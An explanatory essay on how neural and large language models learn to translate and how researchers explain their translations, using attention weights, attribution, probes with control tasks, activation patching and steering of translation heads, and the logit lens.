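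Training on these words would not favour vectors that a person can interpret. In each vector here, the first number is positive for the feminine French nouns and negative for the masculine ones, and the second is positive for manufactured things and negative for living ones. Someone who inspected the network might report that it had learned grammatical gender and the concept of life. But swapping the vectors for *fleur* and "flower" with those for *chien* and "dog" would make the first number group houses with dogs and flowers with books, which corresponds to nothing in either language. Every score for a correct translation would still be 2, and the loss would be the same.

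Ferrando, in *Major Breakthroughs in... Interpretability in Neural Machine Translation (IV)*, observed in 2021 that translation systems were becoming more accurate but harder to understand, and mainly blamed very deep networks with hundreds of millions of parameters. Size is an obstacle. A network with 100 million parameters, which is small for a translation system, does roughly 100 million multiplications for each token. A person doing one per second would need more than three years. But size alone doesn't explain the difficulty, because nobody read all 3.2 million of Koehn and colleagues' phrase pairs either, yet an engineer could quickly look up any of them.

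How a network stores what it has learned is a separate problem, because even the network with two parameters has no entries to look up. If an engineer wants to know what a large network has learned about *bravo*, a computer can search all the parameters but will not find an entry for that word.

Even a complete list of the parameters that matter for *bravo*, and of everything else they affect, would be an explanation only if a person could say what those parameters do together, and there may be no word for it. Some combinations do seem to match human concepts. Balashov describes work at Anthropic that links patterns across many activations, the numbers a network computes while processing a text, to ideas such as smallness. But the loss does not guarantee that such patterns exist or that they cover everything the network does.

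### Translating without training to translate

A large language model usually consists of a decoder alone. It takes the request and the source text as one piece of text and continues it. Its loss has the same form as the translation model's but involves no source sentence. It is computed from the probability the model gave each token in the training text, given the tokens before it. Balashov asks why these models can translate when nothing in training marks one passage as a translation of another.

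One candidate is instruction tuning, which is further training on requests paired with suitable answers, including translations. Balashov thinks it plays a minor role, because earlier models such as GPT-3 could already translate without it, though less reliably on request. When asked to translate a French sentence into English, GPT-3 once continued with another French sentence. On this view, tuning mostly gets a model to use an ability it already has.

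Another candidate is translated text that got into the training data by accident. *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou, Cherry and Foster, 2023) searched for such text in the training data of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. The researchers used a program that labels the language of each word to find passages that mixed English with any of 44 other languages, then searched those passages for sentences with matching meanings. Of all the training passages, about 1.4% were bilingual and 0.34% contained at least one translated sentence. That still came to more than 30 million translation pairs, with thousands even for the rarest languages. Of 100 English-French passages that they read themselves, 20 contained real translations and another 20 had related content, such as a summary in the other language. Most of the rest contained foreign titles and names, conversations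 that switched languages, or unrelated text from the same web page.

The pairs were good enough to learn from. Briakou and colleagues trained an ordinary translation model on 3.3 million of the French-English pairs. It scored 37.3 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100. A model of the same design, trained on the same number of pairs from a standard aligned corpus, scored 38.1.

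To find out whether language models depend on such text, they trained small models with and without it, always on the same total amount of text. These are the average BLEU scores for translation into English from French, German, Spanish and Italian, with no examples in the request:

| Training text | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 12.5 | 24.0 |
| Without passages that contain translations | 5.1 | 22.2 |
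| Without any bilingual passages | 3.9 | 22.4 |
| English only | 1.1 | 17.3 |

Briakou and colleagues removed passages with translations, which made up only 0.5% of the training text, and trained the models again. The smaller model lost more than half its score. Because the researchers deliberately changed the data, this is causal evidence about where that model's ability came from. The larger model lost much less, and nobody repeated the experiment at PaLM's full size. The filters also let some foreign text through, which probably helps to explain how a model trained on "English only" could translate at all.

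They also found that translations in the training data often carry labels such as "French:" or "Français:". When they labelled each language in a request with its own name for itself instead of its English name, PaLM's translations out of English improved by about 14 points on a scale of 100. Much of the gain came from PaLM writing in the right language more often, in 97% of sentences instead of 69%. With five sample translations in the request, the choice of label made no difference.

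Balashov argues that accidental translations cannot fully explain how models learn to translate, because they are rare and other text often separates a sentence from its translation. He suggests that models also learn from texts that are not translations of each other. An English article on climate change and a German one on *Klimawandel* mention many of the same facts in similar ways, so a model can predict both better if it represents the two terms alike. He calls this "Global" learning, as opposed to "Local" learning from translations within one passage, and thinks that each makes the other more effective as training goes on. He compares this to expectation-maximization, the method that trains Model 1. The comparison is loose, since Model 1 alternates between two well-defined calculations, while a neural model learns from both kinds of text through the same adjustments.

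The rarity of translations is a weak argument, given how much 0.5% of the text helped the smaller model. The findings Balashov cites about representations are better evidence. In mT5, a model trained on over a hundred languages without explicit bilingual training, the vectors for "when" in Danish, Spanish, Portuguese, Hebrew and French are close together. In another experiment, small models that learned several artificial languages from separate texts did not develop a common representation of them. Adding some words that the languages shared improved the result considerably. Real languages share names, numbers and borrowed words.

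Balashov's account predicts that larger models will lose less when developers remove translated text. The results for the two sizes fit this prediction, but they also fit a simpler account, in which a larger model learns more from the few translations that the filters missed. Balashov's account also predicts that models can translate between languages that almost never appear side by side, such as Gujarati and Swahili. They reportedly do this decently, but they could be going through English, having learned from accidental translations between English and each of the two languages. To separate the accounts, Balashov proposes training an existing model further on a new pair of languages, once with only translated sentences and once with everything else. Even a clear result would show only what in the training text produced the ability, not what procedure the model follows when it translates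 a sentence.

### How good the translations are now

In the 2025 WMT competition, professional annotators marked errors and scored translations in 15 language pairs. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the human translations reached the top group in only six. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model, was the best system and won in 14. The organizers deliberately chose difficult texts. Transcribed speech was the hardest to translate, probably because the transcripts contained errors, and fiction was the easiest. Systems still had trouble with non-standard writing, specialist terms and, in some languages, grammatical gender.

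Shy-hunyuan-MT came first by automatic scores in all but one language pair, but human judges rated it considerably below the best system. For their 2026 entry, Wu and colleagues tested several automatic measures on the 2025 translations into Chinese and Russian. Given eight translations of a text, the measures picked the one people had rated highest in 11% to 18% of cases, compared with 12.5% for picking at random. Language models that compared the translations in pairs did better, but the best of them agreed with the human choice in only 22% of cases for Chinese and 37% for Russian. For the 2026 competition, WMT (2026) planned to have people compare the output of nearly all the systems and to do without a human translation in many language pairs.

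Typical text no longer shows clear differences between the best systems, so *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,456 inputs that most leading systems get wrong. Each input comes with rules that a correct translation must satisfy. On 911 of the most useful inputs, the best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, satisfied all the rules for 37% to 44% of the texts, depending on which model did the checking. GPT-5.6 Sol did so for 28% to 36%. These figures, from September 2026, come from unusually hard text, so they don't estimate how often ordinary translations are wrong.

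The models could usually translate well once someone had pointed out the difficulty, but they rarely identified it themselves, so few of the failures were due to a lack of vocabulary. When Zouhar and colleagues put the rules into the request, the average share of successful translations rose from 7.3% to 89.8%, though some rules practically give away the answer, for instance by stating which meaning of a word is right. When the models had to write their own rules before translating, the share reached only 13.0%.

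One input, to be translated into Czech, is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record". Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used *sestry*, a word for female nurses. This is likely because *sestra* is the usual Czech word for a nurse, and the only sign of the nurses' sex is the word "men's", which modifies "world record". In a phrase-based system, an engineer could check this explanation by comparing the scores of *sestry* and the alternatives, as the IBM group could with "take" and "make". Google's and OpenAI's engineers could list every multiplication that led their models to *sestry*, but they could not tell from the list whether the explanation was right.

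## Explaining a translation by observing the model

To check an explanation like the one for *sestry*, researchers can observe the model while it translates. They can read its attention weights, estimate how much each earlier word contributed to an output word, or train a second program to find grammatical information in the activations.

### Attention weights as a word alignment

In the worked example with *la maison bleue*, the decoder gave *bleue* the largest attention weight before it produced "blue". Such weights might be read as a word alignment, and as evidence that the model produced "blue" because of *bleue*. Researchers test this interpretation by running the model on a source sentence together with a human translation and recording the weights at each step. They link each word of the translation to the source word with the largest weight, then compare these links with ones that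 people drew.

The usual measure is the alignment error rate, which Franz Och and Hermann Ney introduced in 2000. Annotators mark some links as sure and others as merely possible. If A is the program's set of links, S the sure links, and P the sure and possible links together, then

alignment error rate = 1 − (|A ∩ S| + |A ∩ P|) / (|A| + |S|)

Here |A| is the number of links in A, and A ∩ S contains the links that are in both A and S. Suppose the annotators marked three sure links between *la maison bleue* and "the blue house", and no others. The program links "the" and "blue" correctly, but it links "house" to the full stop at the end of the French sentence. Two of its three links are right, so the rate is 1 − (2 + 2) / (3 + 3), or one third. The measure does not penalize a program for proposing a merely possible link or for leaving it out.

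Early neural translators had a single layer of attention, and it matched human links almost as well as a dedicated program did. *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (2015) reports error rates of 34% to 39% on 508 pairs of English and German sentences, compared with 32% for a statistical program called the Berkeley Aligner. Transformers have attention in every decoder layer, and their weights are much harder to read. Li, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On the Word Alignment from Neural Machine Translation*, measured these error rates for models with six layers:

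| Source of the links | Chinese to English | German to English |
|---|---|---|
| How often words occur together in the corpus | 65.7% | 53.0% |
| Attention, best layer | 45.2% | 54.0% |
| fast_align, a program derived from IBM Model 2 | 36.6% | 26.6% |

For German, even the best layer did slightly worse than simple statistics about which words occur together, and the worst layer had an error rate of 94%. The neural models are worse at matching words than Model 2, although they translate far better than any system built on it.

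Part of the problem is that the decoder computes its weights before the program picks the next word. If the program had picked "house" instead of "blue" in the worked example, the largest weight would still have been on *bleue*. *Accurate Word Alignment Induction from Neural Machine Translation* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2020) therefore took the weights from one step later, when the decoder has the chosen word as its input. With links from both translation directions combined, this lowered the error rate for German and English from 28.1% to 17.9%, compared with 17.8% for GIZA++, a standard implementation of the IBM models. The result depends on choosing the right layer, and averaging the weights over all layers gave an error rate of 45.5%.

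These links are more accurate, but they explain the output less well. The model computes the later weights after it has written "blue", so they cannot have contributed to that choice. *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2021) makes this objection and investigates why the earlier weights so often seem wrong. In the best layer, about 61% of the errors were links to the final punctuation mark or to the marker that ends the source sentence.

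They found that these links to the end tokens have a function. Attention produces a weighted average of values, and the model had learned to give one of the two end tokens a value close to zero. When that token has a large weight, the decoder takes in almost nothing from the source at that step and relies on the words it has already written. For example, when the model translated a German speech that began by addressing colleagues, it needed little from the source to write "gentlemen" after "ladies and". Someone who saw only the weights would conclude that the full stop had produced "gentlemen". The end tokens received most of the attention 49% of the time for prepositions and similar words, which depend heavily on their context, but only 4.5% of the time for auxiliary verbs.

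All these measurements come from models with a separate encoder. A typical large language model has no separate set of attention weights to compare with a word alignment, because each attention head divides its weights among the request, the source text and the translation so far.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

A faithful explanation describes what produced the output, whether or not it sounds plausible. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights explain a model's output faithfully. They used models that classify texts, answer questions or judge whether one sentence follows from another, and left translation for later work. Most of the models used a recurrent network, which processes a text word by word, to compute a vector representing each word in context, and then used attention to combine the vectors.

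Their first experiment compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: how sensitive the output is to small changes in the word's vector, and how much the output changes when the word is removed. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking of words and 0 means no relationship, attention and sensitivity agreed at 0.37 for film reviews and about 0.1 for messages about hockey or baseball. When the researchers used a simpler network that didn't mix information between words, agreement rose to about 0.65 for both. This suggests that mixing causes much of the disagreement. In the original network, the weight on the position of "waste" applies to a vector that also holds information about the rest of the review.

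In the second experiment, Jain and Wallace changed only the weights. One review ended with a complaint about "a waste of time", and the original weights emphasized "waste". They found other weights that emphasized "was" instead, and the model still gave the review a score of 0.01, meaning it was almost certainly negative. Shuffling the weights at random typically changed the score by only 0.006. They argued that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the result. But in a task of finding diabetes in hospital records, where a few telltale words indicate the disease, changing the weights did change the output for diabetic patients.

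Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that attention weights depend on the rest of the model. The model computes them with parameters that it learned together with all the others, but Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights separately for each text without showing that any trained model would produce the replacements. Alternative weights are also easy to find when a model reduces a review, 179 words long on average, to a single score.

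They first trained models in which every word had the same weight. On two of the tasks this made almost no difference, so those tasks could not show anything about attention. For the remaining four, they trained new models to give the same outputs as the originals with weights as different as possible. This worked, although the weights could not differ as much as Jain and Wallace's replacements. They then gave various sets of weights to a simple classifier that looks at each word without its context. These are its scores on two of the tasks, where 1 is perfect:

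| Weights given to the simple classifier | Diabetes | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the classifier itself | 0.699 | 0.888 |
| From the original model | 0.753 | 0.905 |
| From the model trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.700 |

A different model did better with the original weights than with weights it had learned itself, so the original weights contain information about which words matter. The alternative weights guided it poorly on three of the four tasks. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention can provide a plausible explanation, but that researchers should hesitate to treat it as the only faithful one, because a model with quite different weights can give the same answers.

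The second experiment by Jain and Wallace may matter less for translation. A translation model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at each step, so fewer sets of weights should lead to the same word. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports a failed attempt to train models with different weights for question answering and inference, whose outputs are also less restricted than yes-or-no classifications. But the mixing of information affects translation too, because an encoder's vector for *bleue* reflects the rest of the sentence as well.

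More recent work still has this difficulty. Mishra (2024), in *Advancing Explainability in Neural Machine Translation*, found that a model's attention agrees more with the word alignments from fast_align, a separate program, when it is concentrated on fewer words. This correlation does not show that the attention weights describe what produced the translation.

### Dividing the credit for a word

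Attribution methods take a source sentence, the translation so far and the next output word, and score each earlier word by its influence on that output word. A simple method blanks out one word at a time, without changing the model's parameters, and measures how far the probability of the output word falls. Li and colleagues had people link the words of 200 translations produced by their Chinese-English model to the source words. Measured against these links, the blanking method had an error rate of 20.4%, compared with 25.2% for fast_align. On human translations of the same kind of text, the blanking method had done worse than fast_align. A method that explains a model's choices should do better on words the model chose.

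The method can also consider the English words already written. In "Zheng He is a world famous navigator", the Chinese source has no word for "a". If the method considers only the Chinese words, it assigns "a" to the word for "navigator". When it can also consider the English words, it assigns "a" to "is". The Chinese character for the name "He" usually means "and", but the method indicates that the surname "Zheng" in the output helped the model treat it as a name.

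Layer-wise relevance propagation gives shares that add up to a fixed total. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Machine Translation*, applied it to translation to measure how much each source and output word contributes to any activation. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, extended it to the transformer. The calculation starts with the score of the chosen word and works backwards through the layers. At each step, a unit's credit passes to the units that fed into it:

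credit passed from *j* to *i* = credit of *j* × positive contribution of *i* to *j* / all positive contributions to *j*

Suppose the score for "blue" is the sum of three contributions: 3 from unit A, 1 from unit B and −2 from unit C. A gets 3/4 of the credit, B gets 1/4 and C gets nothing. If two thirds of A's value come from *bleue* and one third from the English word "the", A passes 1/2 to *bleue* and 1/4 to "the". If B's value comes equally from *maison* and "the", B passes 1/8 to each. In total *bleue* gets 1/2, *maison* 1/8 and "the" 3/8, so the source has contributed 5/8 of the credit and the translation so far 3/8.

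The result depends on the rule. Another version of the method divides half the credit among the negative contributions, which would give C a share of 1/2 instead of nothing. Voita and colleagues rejected that version because the patterns in its results did not seem reasonable. This is a judgement about plausibility, and it does not show whether the shares they reported are faithful.

In models that translate English into French, the source's share, averaged over 1,000 sentence pairs, fell as the translation grew longer and dropped sharply when the model had to predict whether to stop. Models trained on more sentence pairs, up to 30 million, generally relied more on the source.

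These shares may help explain why models sometimes produce fluent text unrelated to the source. Researchers call this hallucination and usually blame it on the influence of the words already written. In ordinary training, the earlier words come from a human translation, so the model gets no practice in continuing after its own mistakes. Voita and colleagues gave models the beginnings of unrelated French sentences and had them continue. Even one unrelated word caused a large drop in the source's share at every later position. The drop was smallest for a model trained partly on its own candidate translations, a method an earlier study had found to reduce hallucination.

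This fits the usual explanation, but the researchers created the misleading beginnings themselves and did not measure the shares in actual hallucinations. A low share alone is also not a reliable sign of hallucination. Earlier studies had noticed that a hallucinating model puts almost all its attention on punctuation and the end marker, but Ferrando and Costa-jussà found the same pattern when a model correctly wrote "gentlemen".

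In the case of the Czech nurses, a user could delete "men's" from the English sentence and translate it again. If *sestry* becomes a word for male nurses, or its probability changes a lot, "men's" affected the output. If nothing changes, it had little effect in that sentence. But when a sentence contains two signs of the nurses' sex, deleting either one might change nothing, even though deleting both would make the model go wrong. Attribution can therefore miss words that matter. It also answers only part of question 1, about the computation, because it indicates which words affected the output but not what the model did with them.

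### Reading grammar from activations

A probe is a small classifier that learns to read a property from a network's activations. Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017), in *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, trained translation models on TED talks and then froze their parameters. They ran sentences through each encoder, collected the activations for every word, and trained a probe to predict the word's part of speech. Nobody had given the translation models any such labels. These are the probes' accuracies for models that translate into English, measured against labels from automatic taggers:

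| Source language | Model that reads whole words | Model that reads letters |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 89.6% | 95.4% |
| German | 93.5% | 94.6% |
| French | 94.6% | 95.6% |
| Czech | 75.7% | 79.1% |

The Czech figures are probably lower because the probe had to choose among 368 labels, compared with 33 for French. The models that read letters did best on rare words, since endings and prefixes often reveal a word's grammatical category.

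Grammatical categories can thus be read from models that learned only to translate. This bears on the writer Michael Nielsen's question of whether verbs could emerge from a statistical model. But the categories were not always easiest to read from the models that translated best. Adding a second layer to the encoder improved the translations, yet probes did better on the first layer. Belinkov and colleagues suggested that lower layers deal more with the form of words and higher layers more with meaning.

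Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, pointed out that a probe might itself learn the property. It trains on thousands of labelled words, so if the activations reveal that a word is *maison*, the probe can memorize that *maison* is a noun, even if the network doesn't represent nouns at all. Memorizing helps less with *ferme*, which is a noun in *la ferme* ("the farm") and a verb in *il ferme la porte* ("he closes the door"), but most words in a text have one usual label.

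To measure this, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, the same wherever it occurred, and trained the probe on those labels as well. Such a control task has no grammar in it, so a probe can only memorize. They called the difference between the two accuracies selectivity. These are results for ELMo, a language model of the time:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
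|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (weighted sums only) | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The first two probes predict parts of speech equally well, but the second could have memorized nearly all of them. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but lower selectivity, 26.0 against 31.4. The first layer's accuracy may be higher simply because it makes words easier to tell apart.

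This weakens Belinkov and colleagues' conclusion about layers, because their probes typically had a hidden layer of 500 units. They reported similar trends with linear probes, but did not run a control task. Still, memorizing is unlikely to account for all their results. They trained a network to reproduce Arabic sentences instead of translating them. It did so almost perfectly, so its activations must have preserved which words were in each sentence, but probes predicted parts of speech less accurately from these activations than from those of the translation models. Probes also did better on activations from the first layer than on the word vectors that go into it, which contain no information about context.

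Control tasks have critics too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.5% on random labels. That score made it seem the least selective of the probes tested, but other tests suggested that it learned the least by itself. The paper questions whether success with random labels must come entirely from the probe, since the labels depend on which word is present and the activations contain that information.

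Researchers still use these controls and adapt them to new questions. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies random labels to part-of-speech data for African languages. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports on probes for tasks other than translation. The probes predict whether activations copied from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will help the model solve a task. Activations from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could score well just by recognizing the position. To check for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations from the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 real probes beat their controls, on average by 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores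 1. The real probes therefore detected something beyond position.

Even a perfectly selective probe shows only that activations correlate with labels people chose. Suppose each vector in the small network that translates *maison*, *fleur*, *livre* and *chien* had a third number, which was 1 for French words of six letters or more and −1 for shorter ones, and the parameter that multiplies this number was 0. A probe could use the vectors to classify every French word by length without error, even though changing the third numbers would not affect the translations.

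A probe that can predict parts of speech from a translation model's activations does not show whether the model uses them. The model might use some other property that usually goes with being a noun, or the information might be left over from an earlier step and have no effect on the output. To find out, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the translation changes. One way is activation patching, which replaces activations from one run with those from another.

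## Explaining a translation by intervening in the model

Anyone can intervene without access to the model's activations by changing the source sentence and translating it again. Deleting one word at a time can miss words that matter. *A Causal Framework for Explaining the Predictions of Black-Box Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2017) describes a method that varies the whole sentence instead. It generates many sentences similar to the original, has the model translate them, and estimates from the results how much each output word depends on each source word.

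Suppose a model translates "The nurse lost her keys" into French with *infirmière*, the word for a female nurse. That choice might depend on "nurse", on "her" or on both. Two imaginary models could translate four versions of the sentence like this:

| Source sentence | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse lost her keys | *infirmière* | *infirmière* |
| The nurse lost his keys | *infirmière* | *infirmier* |
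| The mechanic lost her keys | *mécanicien* | *mécanicienne* |
| The mechanic lost his keys | *mécanicien* | *mécanicien* |

In model A the gender depends only on the occupation, and in model B only on the pronoun, but both models translate the original sentence the same way. Varying the sentence therefore reveals part of the general procedure (question 2), at least for sentences like these. The method also works on commercial translators whose owners keep the activations private. It doesn't show how a model gets from "her" to *infirmière*. To find that out, researchers have to change something inside the model.

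### How activation patching works

Activation patching needs two prompts. The clean one leads the model to the right answer, and the corrupted one lacks some piece of information. Researchers run the model on the corrupted prompt but replace the activation of one component, such as an attention head, with its activation from the clean prompt. If the right answer becomes much more probable, that component carries some of the missing information. The score for a head is

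Δ = log p(*y* | corrupted prompt, clean activation in this head) − log p(*y* | corrupted prompt)

where *y* is the right next word.

For example, a clean prompt might list "green" with *vert* and "red" with *rouge*, and then give "yellow", for which the right answer is *jaune*. The corrupted prompt pairs "green" with the Spanish *verde* and "red" with the German *rot*, so the model can no longer tell that it should write French. Say that *jaune* now has a probability of only 0.02. These are illustrative results for three heads:

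| Head patched | Probability of *jaune* | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.16 | 2.08 |
| B | 0.021 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.01 | −0.69 |

Head A evidently carries some information about French being the target language. Patching head B makes almost no difference, and patching head C makes the answer worse.

Patching avoids the main weakness of probes, because a number that has no effect on the translation, such as the word length in the small network, gets a Δ of 0. But a patched run combines activations that would never occur together in ordinary use. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026), which studies word order with patching, lists among its limitations the assumption that parts of the computation can be swapped in this way.

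### Heads for the language and heads for the meaning

Researchers first used patching on translations of single words. Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, extended it to whole sentences. They divided translation into two tasks, writing in the right language and writing something that means the same as the source, and made a corrupted prompt for each. Every prompt contained five sentences with answers, followed by a new sentence to translate, and no instructions. For English to French, the prompts looked like this:

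| Prompt | The five answers | Information missing |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Correct French translations | None |
| Language corrupted | Correct translations into various other languages | Which language to write |
| Meaning corrupted | Unrelated French sentences | That the answer should match the source |

The sentences came from FLORES-200, which contains the same sentences in over 200 languages. Lasnier and colleagues used 997 of them to find the heads and another 1,012 to test the results. They studied eleven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with between 270 million and 27 billion parameters. The fullest results are for Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, which they tested in 20 directions, both ways between English and Arabic, Chinese, French, Hindi, Japanese, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish, Swahili and Wolof.

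A sentence has many words, so they also had to choose where to measure Δ. They chose the position where the clean and corrupted prompts led to the most different predictions. Measuring Δ at the first word of the translation instead picked out similar heads, probably because that word usually shows which language the rest will be in.

In each direction only five to ten heads stood out, fewer than 1% of the total, and they were largely the same heads in all 20 directions. The heads that mattered for the language, which Lasnier and colleagues call language heads, were mostly different from those that mattered for the meaning, which they call translation heads. The top 5% of each kind had a Jaccard index (the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in either) of 0.13, which means the groups shared about 23% of their heads. Two random groups of that size would share about 5%, so the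 two kinds are mostly separate but overlap more than chance would predict.

The researchers tested whether these heads could produce a translation by giving the model a sentence with no examples and no request to translate it. They added the heads' average activations from clean prompts to the model's own activations as it generated text, a technique called steering. When they steered about 1% of the heads of each kind, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma translated at least as well as it did with an explicit instruction. The steered model's BLEU score averaged 34.9 for translations out of English. With five examples in the prompt and no steering, the average over all the directions studied was 37.5.

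They also did the reverse, giving the model an ordinary instruction and setting the heads' outputs to zero. Removing 1% of the heads greatly reduced the quality of the translations, and removing randomly chosen heads did much less damage. The errors differed between the two kinds of head, as these results for English to French show:

| Intervention | Typical failure |
|---|---|
| Steering with language heads only | French that doesn't translate the source, such as *Vrai* ("True") |
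| Steering with translation heads only | The right meaning in the wrong language, such as Chinese or Spanish |
| Removing language heads | A switch to another language in mid-sentence |
| Removing translation heads | French that leaves out part of the source |

Without its language heads, the model began a sentence about an ancient astronomer in French but switched to English: "un homme appelé Aristarchus said that the Solar System moved around the Sun". Removing these heads did not stop the model from writing English when it translated into English. Lasnier and colleagues think that English is the default for a model trained mostly on English text, and that the language heads are needed to override it.

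A head's label describes its main effect and does not rule out others. The researchers chose five sentences to illustrate failures of steering. The language heads alone produced a complete French translation of three of them, and the translation heads alone produced French for two.

Results were weaker for languages the models handle less well. For Wolof, patching the 12-billion-parameter Gemma raised the probability of the right word less than for other languages, though the effect came from much the same heads. In the Qwen models, which have trouble writing Swahili, almost no head stood out for that language. Results were also less distinct in very small models. In the smallest Gemma, which scored only 12.2 BLEU with five examples, many heads seemed to be involved, and patching some of them made the right word less probable.

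### What the translation heads carry

The averaged activations of the translation heads seem to work more like an instruction to write an equivalent of the source. The heads are unlikely to carry the meaning of a sentence from one language to the other, though their name could suggest that they do. The clean activations are averaged over prompts with different sentences, so they can hold only what those prompts have in common. A vector averaged over sentences about mice, carbon dioxide and naval blockades cannot indicate that the current sentence is about mice.

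Other results fit this interpretation. The average activations of the translation heads were similar for most directions, and Lasnier and colleagues could use those from one direction in another with little loss, except where Wolof was involved. They also looked up the vocabulary words closest to the vectors. For the top language head in a smaller Gemma, the words were recognizably related to the language. The list for French included "French", "Québec" and "France", and the list for Swahili included "Tanzania" and "Kenya". The lists for the top translation head mixed scripts and languages with no recognizable theme, and "Pokémon" and "Pérez" were near the top for French.

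The corrupted prompts end with the same sentence as the clean ones, so a head that reads "mice" in that sentence can do so in both runs, and patching it changes little. This probably explains why the search missed the heads that match each output word with its source word, which another group had found in a Qwen model. Those heads would matter more to someone asking about a particular word.

In *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) used a contrast that does involve the content. They compared the probability of a correct translation after its own source sentence with its probability after a different one. They then estimated how much of the difference passed through each head at the last position before the translation begins. Patching every head separately would have taken too many runs, so they used an approximation that measures how sensitive the result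 is to each head.

The researchers tested Llama 3.1 and Aya 23, each with 8 billion parameters, on all 56 translation directions among eight languages. Some attention heads were among the 20 most important in every direction. When the researchers replaced the outputs of the ten most helpful heads with averages, BLEU scores fell in all eight target languages, by roughly twice as much as when they did the same to random heads in the same layers. The models also got worse at telling right from wrong answers in a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, which involves no translation. Their judgements of grammar suffered less. These heads therefore seem to do something that several tasks need, but the experiment doesn't show what.

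### Word order, language and content

The order of adjectives and nouns allows a more specific test. In the phrase-based system, this order depended largely on which phrases the system had stored. *Separating Syntax from Language* examines whether language models handle word order separately from the words themselves.

One of its experiments combines two prompts. In the base prompt, the model has to translate "I saw the green car" into French, and the translation already reads *J'ai vu la*. The next word should be *voiture* ("car"), because French puts this kind of adjective after the noun. The other prompt asks for "I saw the red chair" in Dutch and ends in *Ik zag de*, so the next word should be *rode* ("red"). The researchers ran the French prompt and replaced the activations of one layer with those from the Dutch run. In Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, the most probable next word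 changed as follows:

| Layer patched | Most probable next word | What it takes from the Dutch prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Early layers | *voiture* (French, "car") | Nothing |
| From layer 14 | *verte* (French, "green") | Word order |
| From layer 17 | *groene* (Dutch, "green") | Word order and language |
| From layer 19 | *rode* (Dutch, "red") | Word order, language and content |

No French speaker would continue the sentence with *verte*, and neither prompt alone leads the model to produce it. The patch changed whether an adjective or a noun came next without changing the language or the content, so the model must represent word order at least partly separately from both.

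Averaged over many language pairs, the effect is much weaker. For 197 phrases with a noun and an adjective, in eight languages, these are the largest increases in the probability of each kind of word, with the layer where they occurred:

| Model | Only word order changed | Word order and language changed | All three changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT, 1.3 billion parameters | 0.02 (layer 7) | 0.12 (layer 12) | 0.23 (layer 19) |
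| Aya Expanse, 8 billion | 0.10 (layer 11) | 0.52 (layer 19) | 0.65 (layer 31) |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.09 (layer 14) | 0.21 (layer 16) | 0.55 (layer 25) |

The sequence of changes is more consistent than the size of the effects. The researchers also tested the order of verbs and objects and the position of verbs such as "must". In eight of the nine combinations of model and construction, word order changed at an earlier layer than language, and language at an earlier layer than content. In the ninth, word order and language changed at the same layer.

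In Llama 3 and Aya Expanse, a single attention head had most of the influence on word order. During translation into French, the researchers replaced this head's activation with its average for another language. The average for Vietnamese, which also puts the noun first, made little difference, while averages for languages that put the adjective first shifted the prediction slightly towards an adjective. The shift did not appear when these two models translated into German, and the reason is unknown.

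This partly answers question 2. It describes a procedure the models use with many nouns and adjectives, including combinations that no phrase table would contain. But the researchers chose French adjectives that follow the noun and removed or corrected phrases that broke the usual pattern. Their results do not show how a model handles *petite maison* ("little house"), where the adjective comes first, so the procedure might be less general than the rule in a grammar book, or more refined.

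### Whether the models translate through English

If a model determines word order and language before content, it may hold the content in a form that belongs to no particular language, or in something close to English. Wendler and colleagues examined this in 2024 with the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into word probabilities as if that layer were the last. They found that during translation the middle layers of Llama 2 often pointed to an English word before the later layers pointed to the right word in the target language.

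*Separating Syntax from Language* found the same in Llama 3 and Aya Expanse. It also found that the English words favoured in Llama 3's middle layers followed the word order of the target language. When the model translated the German for "I saw the red apple" into French, these layers favoured "apple" over "red", because French puts *pomme* ("apple") before the adjective. When it translated from French into German, they favoured the English adjective, which comes first in German. So the model was not writing an English sentence internally and then translating it. In mGPT, whose training text had no dominant language, no English words appeared.

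The logit lens can only show an activation as a word from the vocabulary. A representation of apples shared equally by all languages might still come out as "apple", because that word is the closest to it in a model trained mostly on English. The method cannot distinguish such a representation from one that is specific to English.

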